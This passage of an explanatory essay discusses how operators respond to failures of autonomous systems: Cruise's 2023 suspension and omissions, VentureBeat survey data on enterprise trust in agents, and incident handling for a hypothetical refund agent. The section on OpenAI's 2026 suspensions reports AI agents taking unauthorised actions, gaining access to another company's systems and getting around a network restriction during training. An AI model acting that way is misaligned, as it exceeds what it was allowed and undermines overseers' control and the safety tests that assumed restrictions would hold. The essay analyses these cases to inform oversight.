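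California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it only the part of the video up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. The timing of the suspension doesn't show which reason prompted it, because the full video revealed both that the car had dragged a pedestrian and that Cruise had left this out.

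In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the same department had asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. The department therefore had a milder response available than suspension. But the August crash was less severe, so the difference between the two responses doesn't show how much withholding information contributed to the suspension.

Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, all over what it had reported or failed to report. It also halted driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Regulators had reason to stop the cars after the crash, and Cruise's conduct also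 led them to doubt its assurances about the repair. Neither the crash nor the conduct fully explains the closure, since the business was also losing a great deal of money.

### OpenAI's suspensions in 2026

OpenAI restricted its agents more than once in 2026 after they took actions nobody had authorised. In July, agents under evaluation gained access to another company's systems. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused one form of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

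On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction, according to Press Trust of India (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Associated Press (2026) linked the pause to other incidents during the summer. Reuters (2026) reported that the company had also shelved a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

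Even if these actions were a tiny share of everything the agents did, that share is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep them running. An agent that has gotten around a restriction may do so again whenever it meets similar conditions, and the operator can no longer rely on safety tests that assumed the restriction would hold. Suspending the agents also gives staff time to learn whether other copies behave the same way.

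The return to use is harder to judge. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the safeguards in place at the time had not closed every route. OpenAI said it would resume the paused work once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't check that condition the way they could check a list of tests with pass marks. Epoch AI has since tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI resumed at least some of the paused work.

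### Whether firms are losing trust in agents

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat appears to show that companies quickly lost trust in autonomous agents (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In July, 75 percent of respondents at firms that use such agents said they let them change live software with only automated checks, or were building systems to allow this within a year, but in August only 56 percent said so. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

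A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance. August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms with agents. If those 118 were a random sample, the 56 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and the fall would be statistically significant if July's survey had at least about 26 respondents at such firms.

But VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members. The share of respondents who made the final decision on AI purchases was 44 percent in July and 53 percent in August. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among these decision-makers, from 88 to 61 percent, and sees a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations. Comparing only decision-makers accounts for their larger share in August, but not for other differences between the groups, such as industry or company size.

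The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the August survey may have reached a different set of firms. The share that expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment barely changed, from 31 to 30 percent. The 56 percent also combines firms that already allow unreviewed changes (32 percent) with firms that only plan to (24 percent) and can more easily decide against it.

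Two surveys a month apart therefore don't establish a trend. Asking the same firms again every few months would give much better evidence. The August survey does give firms a reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61 percent reported at least one agent or language-model feature that passed internal tests and then caused a failure for customers within the past year. A firm with one bad release in 200 counts the same as a firm with one in two, so this figure isn't a failure rate.

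### What to do after a serious error

Suppose the refund agent misreads 20,000 Czech crowns (less than $1,000) as $20,000 and refunds that amount for a returned lamp. The order record also lists the price as 20,000, so the rule that blocks refunds above the order price doesn't stop the payment.

The shop should first contain the damage by having clerks take over all foreign-currency refunds, or all large payments if nobody yet knows the cause. The stopping rules should already allow this. Staff should save the logs and the software version, and they shouldn't install a repair while the agent is still making payments. Knight Capital's losses grew while technicians attempted repairs with trading still under way, which is strong evidence for containing the damage before attempting repairs.

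The shop then looks for similar past cases. If the agent has paid 300 foreign-currency refunds in three months, staff can read them all for $600. Suppose they find four more errors of the same kind, making five in 300, or 1.7 percent. Across all 300,000 requests in those months, that is only 1.7 per 100,000, well within the shop's limit, so staff watching only the overall rate might never have noticed the fault. Staff should also look for any refund with a similar effect, such as one far above the product's usual price, in case their first explanation is wrong. The SEC faulted Knight for fixing only the particular problem behind its 2011 loss, which supports searching broadly.

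In this example, the shop also finds a mistake in its earlier evidence through the search. It had assumed that serious errors occur only in orders worth more than $5,000, which let it test 3,100 of those orders instead of 155,000 requests of every kind. None of the five orders was really worth that much, so the test no longer shows that the agent meets its limit.

Next the shop tells the people affected, whoever answers for the losses, and any regulator entitled to know. It should say what happened, how many cases it has found and what it doesn't yet know, and hand over the full record, not just a summary. Cruise was fined for leaving out important facts, but one company's case can't show how much trust disclosure restores. An explanation that only reassures people can also do harm. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* notes that explanations can keep people relying on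 wrong advice.

The shop can then narrow what the agent may do. If the search found no such errors in dollar refunds, the agent can keep handling those while clerks decide the foreign-currency refunds, about 100 a month, at a monthly cost of $200. If the cause remains unknown, clerks should take over a much wider range of requests. Statistics support this step, since separate error rates show where the risk lies. The experiments on slight control measured people's willingness to use a model and the accuracy of forecasts. They didn't test whether restrictions prevent rare failures, so they don't support this step.

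Finally, before testing the repair, the shop states what evidence would let the agent resume. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 foreign-currency refunds contain a serious error, the shop needs about 3,000 of these refunds without a serious error, and that many would take 30 months to arrive. It can use invented invoices to check within a day whether the agent now converts currencies correctly, but this won't reveal a related fault that nobody thought to test. The shop may decide to leave these refunds with clerks permanently.

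For the agent's other work, reading 155,000 requests would cost $310,000. It would be cheaper to have the payment system send a clerk any payment that would take more than $5,000 out of the account. A misread price could then no longer turn a single payment into a serious error, and the shop would not have to show how often the agent misreads prices. The shop would still need the hourly and per-order caps to limit repeated payments.

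Some experiments suggest that publishing good results would help bring users back. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several in which people relied more on systems they had seen or been told were more accurate. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites others in which people became less averse to an algorithm after evidence that it could learn, including from its mistakes. But a false claim of accuracy could also win people back, so the shop should publish error counts that an outsider can check. It should also keep counting errors after the repair, since Waymo's school-bus violations continued after its recall.
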